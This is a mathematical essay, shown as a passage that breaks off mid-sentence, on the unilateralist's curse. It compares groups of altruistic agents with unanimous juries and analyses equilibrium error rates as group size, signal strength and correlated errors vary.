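In the jury model, a defendant is either guilty or innocent, and each of n jurors receives a private signal that is right with probability p. All the jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. They vote once, without talking first, and the jury convicts only if every juror votes to convict. One vote is therefore enough to acquit, just as one scientist is enough to publish, so the two games have the same structure.

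| Jury under unanimity | Step that any agent can take alone |
|---|---|
| The defendant is innocent | Good state |
| The defendant is guilty | Bad state |
| Voting to acquit | Acting |
| Voting to convict | Staying silent |
| Unanimous conviction | Universal silence |
| Convicting an innocent defendant | Wrongful silence |
| Acquitting a guilty defendant | Wrongful action |
| Probability of guilt needed to convict | 1 − q |

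In the last row, a strict standard of proof corresponds to agents who are very ready to act. *Unanimity under Ambiguity* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2021) sets the loss from a wrongful acquittal at 1 and the loss from a wrongful conviction at 1 + c, so a juror wants to convict when the probability of guilt is at least (1 + c)/(2 + c). If wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as wrongful acquittal, c is 8 and the threshold is 0.9. Such a juror wants to acquit whenever the probability of innocence is above 10 percent, so q is 0.1. Scientists who set q at 0.9 for the airborne virus correspond to a jury that would convict on a 10 percent chance of guilt.

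When jurors are naive, requiring unanimity strongly protects innocent defendants, and a bigger jury protects them more, since any juror can prevent a conviction. Twelve naive jurors whose signals are 70 percent accurate convict an innocent defendant less than once in a million cases, although they also acquit 98.6 percent of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that jurors who allow for one another's votes can produce a high rate of both errors, and that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. Twelve such jurors with a threshold of 0.5 convict 21 percent of innocent defendants and acquit 48 percent of guilty ones. For altruists, the surprising effect of jury size means that having more people who could take a good step can make it more likely that nobody does.

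These figures are for the single non-trivial symmetric equilibrium in Fabrizi and colleagues' jury model. A trivial equilibrium also always exists, in which every juror votes to acquit whatever her signal. This is the universal-action equilibrium again, and it has nothing to recommend it. The non-trivial equilibrium exists if the jurors would want to convict when all their signals pointed to guilt and to acquit when none did. In this equilibrium, a juror with a "guilty" signal always votes to convict, and a juror with an "innocent" signal sometimes does. In the altruists' version, agents stay silent on bad signals and act on some or all of their good ones.

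### How often to act on a good signal

Let x be the probability that an agent acts when her signal is good. In the good state she receives a good signal with probability p, so she stays silent with probability 1 − px. In the bad state she receives one with probability 1 − p and stays silent with probability 1 − (1 − p)x. The likelihood ratio of one agent's silence, r, is the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

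r = (1 − px) / (1 − (1 − p)x)

Now take an agent with a good signal. Her signal alone gives odds of p to 1 − p that the step is good. If she is decisive, all n − 1 of her colleagues are silent, which multiplies the odds by r once for each of them. She will randomise only if acting and staying silent are equally good for her, and this requires the resulting odds to equal the odds at her threshold, q to 1 − q:

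p/(1 − p) × r^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q)

Solving for r gives

r = [q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)]^(1/(n − 1))

Putting this value into the definition of r and solving for x gives

x = (1 − r) / (p − r(1 − p))

For five agents with 70 percent accuracy and a threshold of 0.5, the expression in square brackets is 3/7. Its fourth root is 0.81, so x is 0.42, the rate at which a decisive agent in that group was indifferent. One colleague's silence is then 0.81 times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. Among naive agents, who stay silent only after a bad signal, the ratio would be 0.43.

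When the group is small enough for everyone to follow her impression, the formula gives 1 or more, and x is set to 1. When q is at least as high as p, the formula gives zero or less, and x is set to zero. A lone agent has no colleagues to allow for, so she uses her own signal.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* calculates x for fifteen agents with 75 percent accuracy and a threshold of 0.5. Each agent acts on about 15 percent of her good signals. She usually stays silent after a good signal, even though she thinks it 75 percent likely that publication would do good. The group still publishes 43 percent of the time in the bad state and 82 percent in the good one. Naive agents with the same signals would publish 98.7 percent of the time in the bad state.

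The rule makes an agent indifferent between publishing and staying silent when her choice is decisive, so how often she publishes depends on how much she can infer from her colleagues' silence. A commenter on the post asked whether the rule could be stated more simply, as each agent acting just often enough that, if all of them shared her opinion, the group would act with the probability she gives to the good state. That version would give a different result. If all fifteen agents had good signals, the group would publish 75 percent of the time under the commenter's version, but just over 90 percent of the time under the actual rule.

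### Why the number of actors settles

With a threshold of 0.5, an agent with a good signal is indifferent when her colleagues' silence exactly cancels that signal, so all their silences together must count as much as one bad signal. This is true whether she has four colleagues or ninety-nine, so each silence must be much weaker evidence in the larger group. That can only happen if agents with good signals stay silent much more often. Fabrizi and colleagues make the same point about jurors, whose votes to convict must become less reliable signs of guilt as the jury grows.

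How much agents can infer from universal silence depends on how likely that silence is in each state. In a large group, that likelihood depends only on the expected number of agents who act. So in equilibrium that number stays fixed as the group grows, and each agent becomes less likely to act.

The same reasoning gives the exact values. In a large group, nobody acts with probability e^(−λG) in the good state and e^(−λB) in the bad state, so the likelihood ratio of universal silence is e^(−(λG − λB)). This must turn the odds from p/(1 − p) into q/(1 − q), which means that

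λG − λB = L, where L = ln[(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p))]

Agents act only on good signals, and these are p/(1 − p) times as common in the good state as in the bad one. The expected numbers of actors are in the same proportion:

λG/λB = p/(1 − p)

The difference and the ratio together leave one possible value for each number:

λB = (1 − p)L / (2p − 1)

λG = pL / (2p − 1)

As n grows, the chance of wrongful action therefore approaches 1 − e^(−λB) and the chance of wrongful silence approaches e^(−λG), while x is close to L/((2p − 1)n). *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* gives the same two limits in a different form and credits them to Feddersen and Pesendorfer.

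When p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, L is 0.85. As n grows, the expected number of actors approaches 0.64 in the bad state and 1.48 in the good one. The probability x that an agent with a good signal acts is about 2.12/n, or about 1 in 470 in a group of a thousand.

### A large group does worse than one agent

The next table gives results for signals that are 70 percent accurate and a threshold of 0.5. The average error is the mean of the two error rates, since the states are equally likely. The last column shows the average error if the same agents were naive.

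| Number of agents | x | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence | Average error | Average error, naive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 51.0% | 9.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 49.9% | 14.1% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 48.8% | 17.8% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 47.9% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 47.1% | 22.5% | 34.8% | 50.0% |
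| Limit | 0 | 47.0% | 22.7% | 34.9% | 50.0% |

Two agents behave exactly like naive ones, and the chance of wrongful action rises from 30 percent with one agent to 51 percent with two. Adding more agents then makes wrongful action slightly less likely. But because the agents are more restrained, they also miss more of the good steps, and wrongful silence more than doubles between two agents and a hundred. Most of the change has happened by the time there are ten.

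Careful agents do much better than naive ones. A naive group of a hundred takes almost every action it considers, good or bad, so it errs half the time. But a careful group of the same size still errs more often than a single agent would, even though it has a hundred times as much evidence.

The loss comes from how the agents use that evidence. In a group of a hundred, about 70 agents have good signals in the good state and about 30 in the bad one. Anyone who could count the signals would hardly ever mistake one state for the other. But each agent with a good signal acts only about 2 percent of the time, so on average 1.5 agents act in the good state and 0.6 in the bad one. Whether anybody acts then depends largely on chance. A lone agent adds no such noise, because she acts on every good signal.

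Choosing a different x wouldn't solve this. In a large group that acts only on good signals, the two errors have a fixed relation:

wrongful silence = (1 − wrongful action)^(p/(1 − p))

A lone agent's rates of wrongful action and wrongful silence are both 30 percent. To bring its wrongful action down to that level, a large group would have to accept a wrongful silence rate of 44 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, the equilibrium is the point on the curve of possible tradeoffs between the two errors where their sum is smallest.

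An outside observer also learns little from the group's behaviour. If a large group stays silent, the probability that the step was good is 30 percent, the same as after a single bad signal. If somebody acts, it is 62 percent, compared with 70 percent when a lone agent acts. By contrast, silence among a hundred naive agents would be almost conclusive evidence that the step was bad, but it would almost never occur.

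Bostrom and colleagues say that a policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the group should be expected to take neither too many steps nor too few. With a threshold of 0.5, the careful group takes 62 percent of steps in the limit, which is too many because only half are good. With a threshold of 0.6 it takes 41 percent, which is too few. With a threshold of about 0.56 it takes half and so meets the standard, but it still takes 36 percent of the bad steps and misses 36 percent of the good ones. Taking the right number of steps is therefore a weak test of whether a group decides well.

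### Could the agents settle on something better?

Identical agents would not do better by sharing a different rule. The best rule they can share is an equilibrium, as McLennan's work on common-interest games implies and Armstrong proved for unilateral action. The only other candidate below q = p is universal action, which does worse. A group that can combine its members' judgments avoids the problem. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that majority rule and many other voting rules make both errors much rarer. The agents' other options require them to follow different rules from one another.

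Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, question whether voters would stay in the equilibrium. They cite their companion paper's result that the bad outcome under unanimity depends on unstable equilibria.

The two-signal model has one form of instability. If one agent starts to act on more of her good signals and the others know it, her silence reveals more, so a colleague who is decisive has a stronger reason to hold back. As the colleagues act less, their silence reveals less, which gives the first agent a stronger reason to act. With a threshold of 0.5, this continues until she follows her impression and the others never act. This is the division of roles that Armstrong pointed out, and the agents then make no more mistakes than a lone agent.

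That drift requires agents to learn one another's habits. Laboratories that face similar decisions for years might do so, and one of them might become known as the one that publishes. Scientists who face a single decision, and may not know who else has the result, can't learn one another's habits. The symmetric equilibrium is still the natural prediction for them, even if it wouldn't last long among people who knew each other.

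### How the threshold changes the result

The 47 percent chance of wrongful action applies to a threshold of 0.5. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that at other thresholds the chance of a mistake can be close to zero or close to one. The next table shows the limit for a very large group, with accuracy still at 70 percent.

The table gives the expected loss because a plain average of the two errors is a poor measure when they differ in seriousness. Losses can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the weights on the two errors, q and 1 − q, change with the threshold.

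| Threshold q | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence | Loss, careful group | Loss, lone agent | Loss, naive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 0.5% | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.4 | 60.9% | 11.2% | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 22.7% | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 28.2% | 46.2% | 0.177 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 0.69 | 3.5% | 92.1% | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.345 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

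When q is 0.1, groups of one or two agents take every step, while agents in groups of three or four follow their impressions. Groups of three take 66 percent of harmful steps, groups of four take 76 percent, and groups of ten take 86 percent. The share approaches 90 percent as the number of agents grows.

In this case, once there are at least three agents, harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows, despite the agents' careful reasoning. The agents accept this because they care much more about the good steps, and with four or more agents they miss fewer than one in a hundred of those. Their expected loss is lowest with four agents, at 0.042, and then rises to 0.047. Even a very large group does slightly better than a lone agent or a naive group, which both take every step.

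At higher thresholds the comparison with a lone agent reverses, and a very large careful group does worse. With signals that are 70 percent accurate, this happens whenever q is between about 0.38 and 0.7. Throughout this range the careful group still does better than a naive group, and its advantage grows with the threshold because careful agents act less when the potential harm is more serious. Naive agents act on every good signal in this range, so a large naive group takes almost every harmful step however serious the harm.

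When q is just below p, agents in a group hardly act at all. A lone agent with a threshold of 0.69 acts on every good signal, because the signal makes her 70 percent confident. If a second agent can also take the step, each should act on only 11 percent of her good signals. Even slight discouraging evidence would bring either agent below the threshold, so each must act so rarely that her silence is almost no evidence against acting. Wrongful silence rises from 30 percent with one agent to 85 percent with two and 92 percent in a very large group.

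When q is at least p, nobody acts on a good signal unless the agents are in the universal-action equilibrium. Careful and naive agents behave alike in this range, because even a naive agent finds her own evidence too weak to justify acting.

The scientists with the airborne virus have a high threshold for publishing. Suppose that q is 0.9 and that their signals are 95 percent accurate, which is just good enough for a lone scientist to publish on a good signal. She then makes each type of error 5 percent of the time. In the bad state, the chance that at least one scientist publishes is 40 percent with ten naive scientists and 99 percent with a hundred. With ten careful scientists it is only 4.3 percent, and it falls toward 4.1 percent as their number grows.

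Careful reasoning thus keeps the risk of a harmful publication close to that of a lone scientist. The risk is slightly higher for two scientists, at 5.6 percent, and lower for any group of four or more. But the chance of wrongly withholding a result that would help people prepare defences rises from 5 percent for one scientist to 21 percent for two, 42 percent for ten and 45 percent in the limit. The expected loss rises from 0.025 to 0.041, even though the threshold implies that withholding a useful result is a much less serious error than publishing a harmful one.

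### Better signals and uncertain priors

More accurate signals reduce both errors, but a large group still errs more often than a lone agent. With a threshold of 0.5 and 90 percent accuracy, wrongful action settles at 24 percent and wrongful silence at 8.4 percent. Their average is 16.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for a lone agent. At 99 percent accuracy, the average is 2.8 percent, compared with 1 percent. The gap therefore narrows from 6.2 to 1.8 percentage points, but the ratio between the two error rates rises. A large group makes 1.2 times as many mistakes as a lone agent when signals are 70 percent accurate, 1.6 times as many at 90 percent and 2.8 times as many at 99 percent.

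Changing the prior affects the agents' behaviour in the same way as changing their threshold. Suppose that only one such step in five does good, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4, as she would with even odds and a threshold of 0.8. If her signals are 70 percent accurate, neither she nor anyone like her will act. A group whose members share a threshold can therefore go from acting often to never acting because they become more pessimistic about the kind of step they face.

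Agents may also be unsure of the prior. Fabrizi and colleagues study jurors who know only that the prior lies within some range, and who choose the vote with the best worst-case expected result over that range. The argument from decisiveness no longer works for these jurors, because the prior that is worst for a juror can depend on how she votes. Randomising her vote can then protect her against uncertainty about the prior, a benefit it never gives a juror who knows the prior.

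This allows new kinds of equilibrium. In some, jurors randomise after either signal. In another, which mirrors the usual one, they always vote to acquit on an "innocent" signal and sometimes do so on a "guilty" one. Altruists who followed that rule would act on every good signal and some bad ones, so uncertainty about the prior does not necessarily make a group more cautious. Matthew Ryan, one of the co-authors, had earlier set out to extend the jury result to such voters. With them too, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above zero as the jury grows.

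All of these limits depend on signals having only two strengths, so an agent's most encouraging evidence is a single good signal of accuracy p. With graded signals, some agents may have evidence strong enough to justify acting no matter how many colleagues stay silent.

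## When the group's error persists and when it disappears: the strength of the best evidence

Real evidence varies in strength. One scientist may have a vague feeling that publishing the virus would help, while another may have worked through the likely defences and weapons in detail. If there is a limit to how strong the evidence that a step is good can be, both errors persist in groups of careful agents of any size, but if there is no limit, both fall towards zero as the group grows.

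### A cutoff that rises with the group

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the jury model's two signals with a continuous range. In the altruists' version, each agent's signal is also a number, and higher numbers are stronger evidence that the step is good. Agents act if their signal is above a cutoff t and stay silent otherwise.

Let ℓ(t) be the likelihood ratio of a signal exactly at the cutoff, and let FG(t) and FB(t) be the chances that an agent's signal falls below the cutoff in the good and bad states. An agent whose signal is exactly t must be indifferent when she is decisive, so with even prior odds

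ℓ(t) × [FG(t)/FB(t)]^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of one colleague's silence, and it is below 1. If the cutoff stayed the same as n grew, the colleagues' combined silence would outweigh the agent's own signal, so the cutoff has to rise. With a higher cutoff, an agent needs stronger evidence to act, and each colleague's silence is less revealing because even people with fairly encouraging evidence now hold back.

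Duggan and Martinelli prove that agents respond to their signals in only one symmetric cutoff equilibrium. If likelihood ratios rise strictly with the signal, nobody has to randomise, because an agent whose signal is above the cutoff strictly prefers to act and one whose signal is below it strictly prefers not to. They also use the continuous model to reinterpret randomising in the two-signal model. Suppose all good signals are equally convincing but differ in some irrelevant detail, such as the hour they arrived. If agents act only when that detail falls in a certain range, the group behaves as if each agent had randomised.

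### The limit when evidence has a ceiling

Let M be the highest value that the likelihood ratio can take. In a very large group the cutoff is close to the top of the scale, so whoever acts has evidence of strength close to M. Each agent is then about M times as likely to act in the good state as in the bad one, which means that

λG = MλB

In the two-signal model this ratio was p/(1 − p). With M in its place, the same calculation gives

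λB = ln(M(1 − q)/q) / (M − 1)

The formula applies only if M is greater than q/(1 − q). Otherwise no evidence can meet the threshold, and everyone stays silent.

The table gives the limits for a threshold of 0.5.

| Strongest possible evidence M | λB | λG | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.85 | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.47 | 24.0% | 8.4% |
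| 99 | 0.05 | 4.64 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.007 | 6.91 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

When M is large, the probability of wrongful silence is close to 1/M and the probability of wrongful action is close to ln(M)/M. Both approach zero only as M grows without bound.

The formula does not depend on how often agents receive their strongest evidence. Suppose that 99 agents in 100 learn nothing, and the other gets a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. A large enough group will end up with the same errors, 24 and 8.4 percent, as one in which every agent gets such a signal. Better ordinary evidence would not help a very large group either, unless it also strengthened the best evidence an agent can receive.

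A ceiling also limits what an outsider can infer when nobody acts. *Voting to persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) models a committee advising a decision maker who shares its members' goal but is more reluctant to change the status quo. If there is a ceiling on the strength of the evidence that would lead a member to object, even a unanimous vote for change from an enormous committee can't persuade a sufficiently reluctant decision maker. Without a ceiling, a large enough committee can persuade any decision maker. Similarly, for altruists with a threshold of 0.5, the inaction of a very large group has a likelihood ratio of 1/M, so it counts against the step exactly as much as one agent's strongest possible evidence would count in its favour.

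### The theorems, and a disagreement about them

The condition for both errors to vanish first appeared in auction theory. Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the winning bid in a sealed-bid auction to approach the object's true value as the number of bidders grows. Di Tillio and colleagues describe this condition as unbounded informativeness in the upper tail, meaning that high enough signals must favour high values over low ones by an arbitrarily large factor. No bidder has to know the value.

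*Convergence results for unanimous voting* (Martinelli, 2002) derives a necessary condition, equivalent to Milgrom's, for a unanimous jury to reach the verdict that perfect information would support. If certain continuity assumptions hold as well, the condition guarantees that juries have equilibria whose verdicts approach the right one as the jury grows. In *Informative voting and condorcet jury theorems with a continuum of types* (Meirowitz, 2002), each voter's signal is a probability between 0 and 1, and large groups almost surely decide correctly even under unanimity. Meirowitz attributes this to the presence of perfectly or nearly perfectly informative signals.

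The literature looks contradictory on this point because Duggan and Martinelli's work exists in several versions. In the abstract of their 1998 working paper, they say that the probability of a mistake under unanimity is bounded above zero, and in the introduction they call the inferiority of unanimity "fully general". However, later authors, including Wong and colleagues, credit the published article with showing that unanimity can succeed.

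The 1998 paper proves a narrower result than its abstract states. The theorem assumes that the ratio of the two signal distributions' hazard rates stays between two fixed positive numbers. A hazard rate is the probability density at a signal divided by the probability of a signal at least that high. At the lowest signals, which are the best evidence of innocence, this ratio equals the likelihood ratio. The assumption therefore rules out arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence, so the proof doesn't cover cases such as normally distributed signals.

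A revision with the same title, Duggan and Martinelli (1999), already says that the probability of a mistake may go to zero without the condition. The published article, Duggan and Martinelli (2001), states that the probability of a mistake under unanimity stays above zero if and only if there are no arbitrarily strong signals of innocence. So the 1998 abstract overstated a correct theorem, and the later versions are consistent with that theorem.

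Since innocence corresponds to the good state, a large group of careful altruists can avoid both errors only if evidence that the step is *good* can be arbitrarily strong. Arbitrarily strong evidence that the step is bad is not enough, because an agent with conclusive evidence of danger can hold back but can't stop others from acting.

If any agent can instead veto a step, the errors disappear in a large group only if evidence that the step is bad can be arbitrarily strong.

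Arbitrarily strong evidence also removes some of the odd equilibria of the two-signal model. There is no equilibrium in which every agent always stays silent, however high the threshold, because any agent will sometimes have evidence strong enough to meet it. For the same reason, there is no equilibrium in which one agent makes all the decisions while the others always stay silent.

### An example in which group size makes no difference

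In an example from Duggan and Martinelli, only evidence *against* the step is unlimited. In the altruists' version, each agent's signal s is the size of a warning, so low signals are now the encouraging ones. Warnings follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. The average warning is M times as large in the bad state as in the good one. A warning close to zero has a likelihood ratio of M, which is the best evidence an agent can have that the step is good. A very large warning is overwhelming evidence that the step is bad.

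If the average warning in the bad state is 1, agents act when their warning is smaller than

s* = ln(M(1 − q)/q) / ((M − 1)n)

In the good state, one agent stays silent with probability e^(−Ms*), so all n stay silent with probability e^(−nMs*). Since s* is proportional to 1/n, n cancels out, as it also does in the bad state. So neither error rate depends on group size, and each equals the limit given by the general formula. With M = 9 and a threshold of 0.5, a lone agent and a group of a million both take 24 percent of harmful steps and miss 8.4 percent of good ones.

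This is because only the smallest warning affects the group's decision. In either state, the smallest of n exponential warnings has the same distribution as a single warning divided by n. Once agents rescale their cutoff for the size of the group, the smallest warning is exactly as informative as one agent's warning. Di Tillio and colleagues find the same result for Gumbel-distributed errors, where the highest estimate is equally accurate however many estimates there are. Theirs is the same example on a different scale, because minus the logarithm of an exponential warning is an estimate with Gumbel error.

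### Normal errors and two-valued signals compared

Now suppose the step's value is +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and each agent's estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. An estimate x has a likelihood ratio of e^(2x), which has no upper limit. The ratio is 7.4 for an estimate of +1 and about 400 for +3. With a threshold of 0.5, a lone agent acts on any estimate above zero and is right 84 percent of the time.

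The table compares these agents with careful agents who have two-valued signals of the same accuracy. The figures for normal errors come from solving the cutoff equation numerically for each group size.

| Number of agents | Cutoff, normal errors | Wrongful action, normal | Wrongful silence, normal | Wrongful action, two-valued | Wrongful silence, two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
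| 2 | 0.54 | 12.1% | 10.3% | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.14 | 7.8% | 5.3% | 31.7% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 32.1% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.46 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 12.8% |

A lone agent does equally well with either kind of signal. A group of a hundred takes almost a third of harmful steps when signals are two-valued, but only one in seventy when errors are normally distributed.

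In the group of a hundred with normal errors, agents act only if their estimate is above 2.63, which means their evidence favours the good state by at least about 190 to 1. The expected number of agents with such evidence is 5.2 in the good state (λG) and 0.014 in the bad state (λB). As the group grows from one agent to a thousand, λG rises from 0.84 to 6.9 and λB falls from 0.16 to 0.004, which is the pattern a group needs to avoid both errors.

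Most of the improvement comes early, as in an example from Martinelli where convergence may be reasonably fast for small committees. Further improvement is slow. Ten agents acting unilaterally make about as many mistakes as three who average their estimates, a hundred do about as well as five or six, and a thousand about as well as eight. Meirowitz proves that with signals like these, a large enough group always decides better than one agent, though a small group may not. In the example here, even two agents do better than one.

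The errors still vanish when the threshold is higher. With q at 0.9, as for the airborne virus, a lone scientist with normal errors takes 1.8 percent of harmful steps but misses 54 percent of good ones. Ten scientists take 1.6 percent and miss 15 percent, and a hundred take 0.7 percent and miss 3 percent. The group withholds fewer useful results as it grows because it becomes more likely that someone has evidence that meets the high standard. In the two-signal example with the same threshold, adding careful scientists made the group withhold far more useful results.

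### Steps that can have any value

Real steps rarely have a value of either +1 or −1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best common threshold, T(n), for steps whose value V follows a standard normal distribution, as do the errors. T(n) is a cutoff on the estimated value, whereas q is a probability. The next table extends their calculation to ten and a hundred agents and also shows how the threshold affects individual and group action.

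| Number of agents | Threshold T(n) | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that the group takes a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 24% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4% | 13% |

As the group grows, each agent's chance of acting falls from 50 percent to 4 percent, but the group's chance of acting stays between 50 and 51 percent at every size in the table. Half of all steps are good, so the group acts almost exactly as often as it should. Larger groups are also better at choosing which steps to take, although even a hundred agents take 13 percent of the harmful ones.

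Most of those mistakes do little damage, because they involve steps whose value is close to zero. The average gain per step is therefore a better measure. It rises from 0.28 for a lone agent to 0.33 for five, 0.35 for twenty and 0.37 for a hundred, out of a possible 0.40, whereas it falls for naive agents.

Integration by parts shows that the average gain from using any threshold T equals the probability density of the group's highest estimate at T. The best threshold, T(n), is therefore the most likely value of the highest estimate. Because steps are worth zero on average, T(n) is close to the amount by which the highest estimate typically exceeds the true value, which is 1.54 for ten agents and 2.51 for a hundred. By acting only above T(n), agents in effect subtract the expected exaggeration from the highest estimate and act if the result is positive.

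### Why the tail of the error distribution matters

This correction works only as well as agents can predict the exaggeration. As the group grows, the highest of its normally distributed errors becomes larger but more predictable. The standard deviation is 1 for a single error, 0.59 for the highest of ten, 0.43 for the highest of a hundred and 0.35 for the highest of a thousand. In a very large group of n agents, the highest error is close to √(2 ln n), and its standard deviation is close to 1.28/√(2 ln n).

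That rate is very slow. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the standard deviation of an average, but halving the standard deviation of the highest error requires raising the number of agents to roughly the fourth power, for example from a hundred to a hundred million.

The highest error becomes predictable because the normal curve falls away faster and faster. Of the normal errors that exceed 1, 14 percent also exceed 2. Of those that exceed 3, only 2.3 percent exceed 4, and of those that exceed 5, only 0.3 percent exceed 6. So the highest of many errors is unlikely to be much larger than the next few, and the range it is likely to fall in narrows as the number of errors grows.

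This narrowing doesn't happen when the errors have an exponential tail, as in the Laplace distribution. If that distribution has standard deviation 1, 24 percent of the errors that exceed any positive level exceed it by 1 or more. Adding agents raises the highest error, but its standard deviation settles at about 0.91, only slightly less than that of a single error. Di Tillio and colleagues prove more generally that if the hazard rate of the errors rises without limit, as it does for the normal distribution, the highest of many estimates reveals the true value. If the hazard rate approaches a finite positive level, the highest estimate keeps a random error with a Gumbel distribution however many agents there are.

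The next table shows how this affects careful agents in the model with values of +1 and −1, again with a threshold of 0.5. The errors have standard deviation 1 in every row. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal but has exponential tails. Each of the last three columns gives wrongful action first and wrongful silence second.

| Shape of the errors | Strongest evidence M | One agent | Ten agents | Very large group |
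|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no limit | 15.9% / 15.9% | 5.4% / 3.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Logistic | 38 | 14.0% / 14.0% | 10.2% / 3.3% | 9.4% / 2.4% |
| Laplace | 17 | 12.2% / 12.2% | 15.5% / 3.6% | 16.3% / 4.9% |

Laplace errors are the best kind for a lone agent, because most of them are small, and the worst for a very large group, because its result depends on the rare large ones. The large group's average error is 10.6 percent, slightly below the lone agent's 12.2 percent, so a ceiling on the evidence doesn't always make a large group worse than one agent. But the average is lowest with three or four agents, at about 8.2 percent, and rises as more join. For errors added to a true value, Di Tillio and colleagues show that every additional agent makes the highest estimate more accurate if and only if the logarithm of −ln F is concave, where F(x) is the chance of an error no larger than x. Normal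 and logistic errors satisfy this condition, Gumbel errors are exactly on the boundary, and Laplace errors violate it above their centre.

Errors with still heavier tails make extreme estimates almost worthless as evidence. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but produces very large errors fairly often. With Cauchy errors of unit scale, the most convincing estimate is about +1.4, which is 5.8 times as probable in the good state as in the bad one. An estimate of +10 is only 1.5 times as probable, since it is almost certainly a large error in either state. Careful agents would then act only on estimates close to +1.4 and ignore higher ones. Even so, a very large group would take 31 percent of harmful steps and miss 12 percent of good ones.

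Errors with a strict maximum are the opposite extreme. If all errors between −1.73 and +1.73 are equally likely, which also gives a standard deviation of 1, an estimate above 0.73 is impossible in the bad state, so it proves that the step is good. Agents who act only on such an estimate never take a harmful step. In the good state, each agent has a 58 percent chance of getting one, so all ten agents in a group miss out in only about 2 of 10,000 cases.

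### Which kind of evidence people have

Judgments of risk come in degrees, which a model with only two signals can't capture. It is harder to say whether they have a ceiling. Duggan and Martinelli describe a ceiling in both directions as a case where a juror can never be arbitrarily sure of either guilt or innocence. Most people who assess a new and dangerous technology are probably in that position, because they can't rule out a mistake in their own reasoning.

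Suppose an expert's analysis has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and flawed analyses make the step look safe half the time whatever the truth is. A convincing case for safety will then appear at least 0.5 percent of the time when the step is harmful, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 200, however careful the analysis looks. With q at 0.9, a very large group of careful scientists whose evidence has this ceiling would take 1.5 percent of harmful steps and miss 4.4 percent of good ones. These errors don't disappear, but they are much smaller than the 4.1 and 45 percent that the same formula gives for two-valued signals with 95 percent accuracy.

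How much a ceiling matters also depends on the size of the group. In the example with normal errors, the cutoff corresponds to evidence of 22 to 1 with ten agents, 190 to 1 with a hundred and about 1,000 to 1 with a thousand. A ceiling of 200 would make little difference to ten agents, who seldom need evidence that strong, but it would be decisive for a thousand, whose cutoff is well above it. Few dangerous results are known to a thousand people, so most real groups are affected more by whether evidence of 20 or 50 to 1 in favour of a step ever occurs than by whether evidence has a ceiling at all.

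For some steps, such evidence may be hard to find. One working demonstration can show that a published genome allows someone to build a weapon, but no single experiment can show that nobody will ever find a harmful use for it. Evidence of danger can then be much stronger than evidence of safety, as in the example with exponential warnings. That suits a group in which any member can block a step, but a group in which any member can take the step needs strong evidence of safety instead. For other steps, the evidence in favour can be stronger. A large trial might give a drug company overwhelming evidence that a treatment works, though it could still miss rare side effects.

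Agents also have to know how their own errors are distributed, and few people have judged enough comparable steps to learn how often they are badly wrong. Suppose that careful agents use the cutoffs for normal errors when their errors follow the Laplace distribution. With ten agents, the group takes 13 percent of harmful steps when it expects to take 5 percent. With a hundred, it takes 26 percent when it expects to take 1.4 percent, and with a thousand, 60 percent when it expects to take 0.4 percent. These agents allow correctly for their colleagues' silence, and each becomes more reluctant to act as the group grows. But they underestimate how often somebody will be wildly overoptimistic, so the chance of a harmful action rises with group size almost as it would if they were naive.

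## Agents who share a source of error

Scientists who assess the same virus often read the same papers, use the same models and learned from the same teachers. If one of these sources is misleading, it tends to push all their estimates in the same direction. Until now each agent's error has been independent of the others'. To drop that assumption, split the error d in each agent's estimate into two parts:

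d = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × e

C is the same for every agent, and e is private to each. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so the total error still has standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. When ρ is 0 the errors are independent, and when ρ is 1 all the agents have the same estimate.

### Naive agents: slower growth, but still growth

For any given value of C, only the private errors differ between agents, and these are independent. An agent then stays silent with probability Φ((−V − √ρ C)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The group's chance of acting is an average over the possible values of C, written E:

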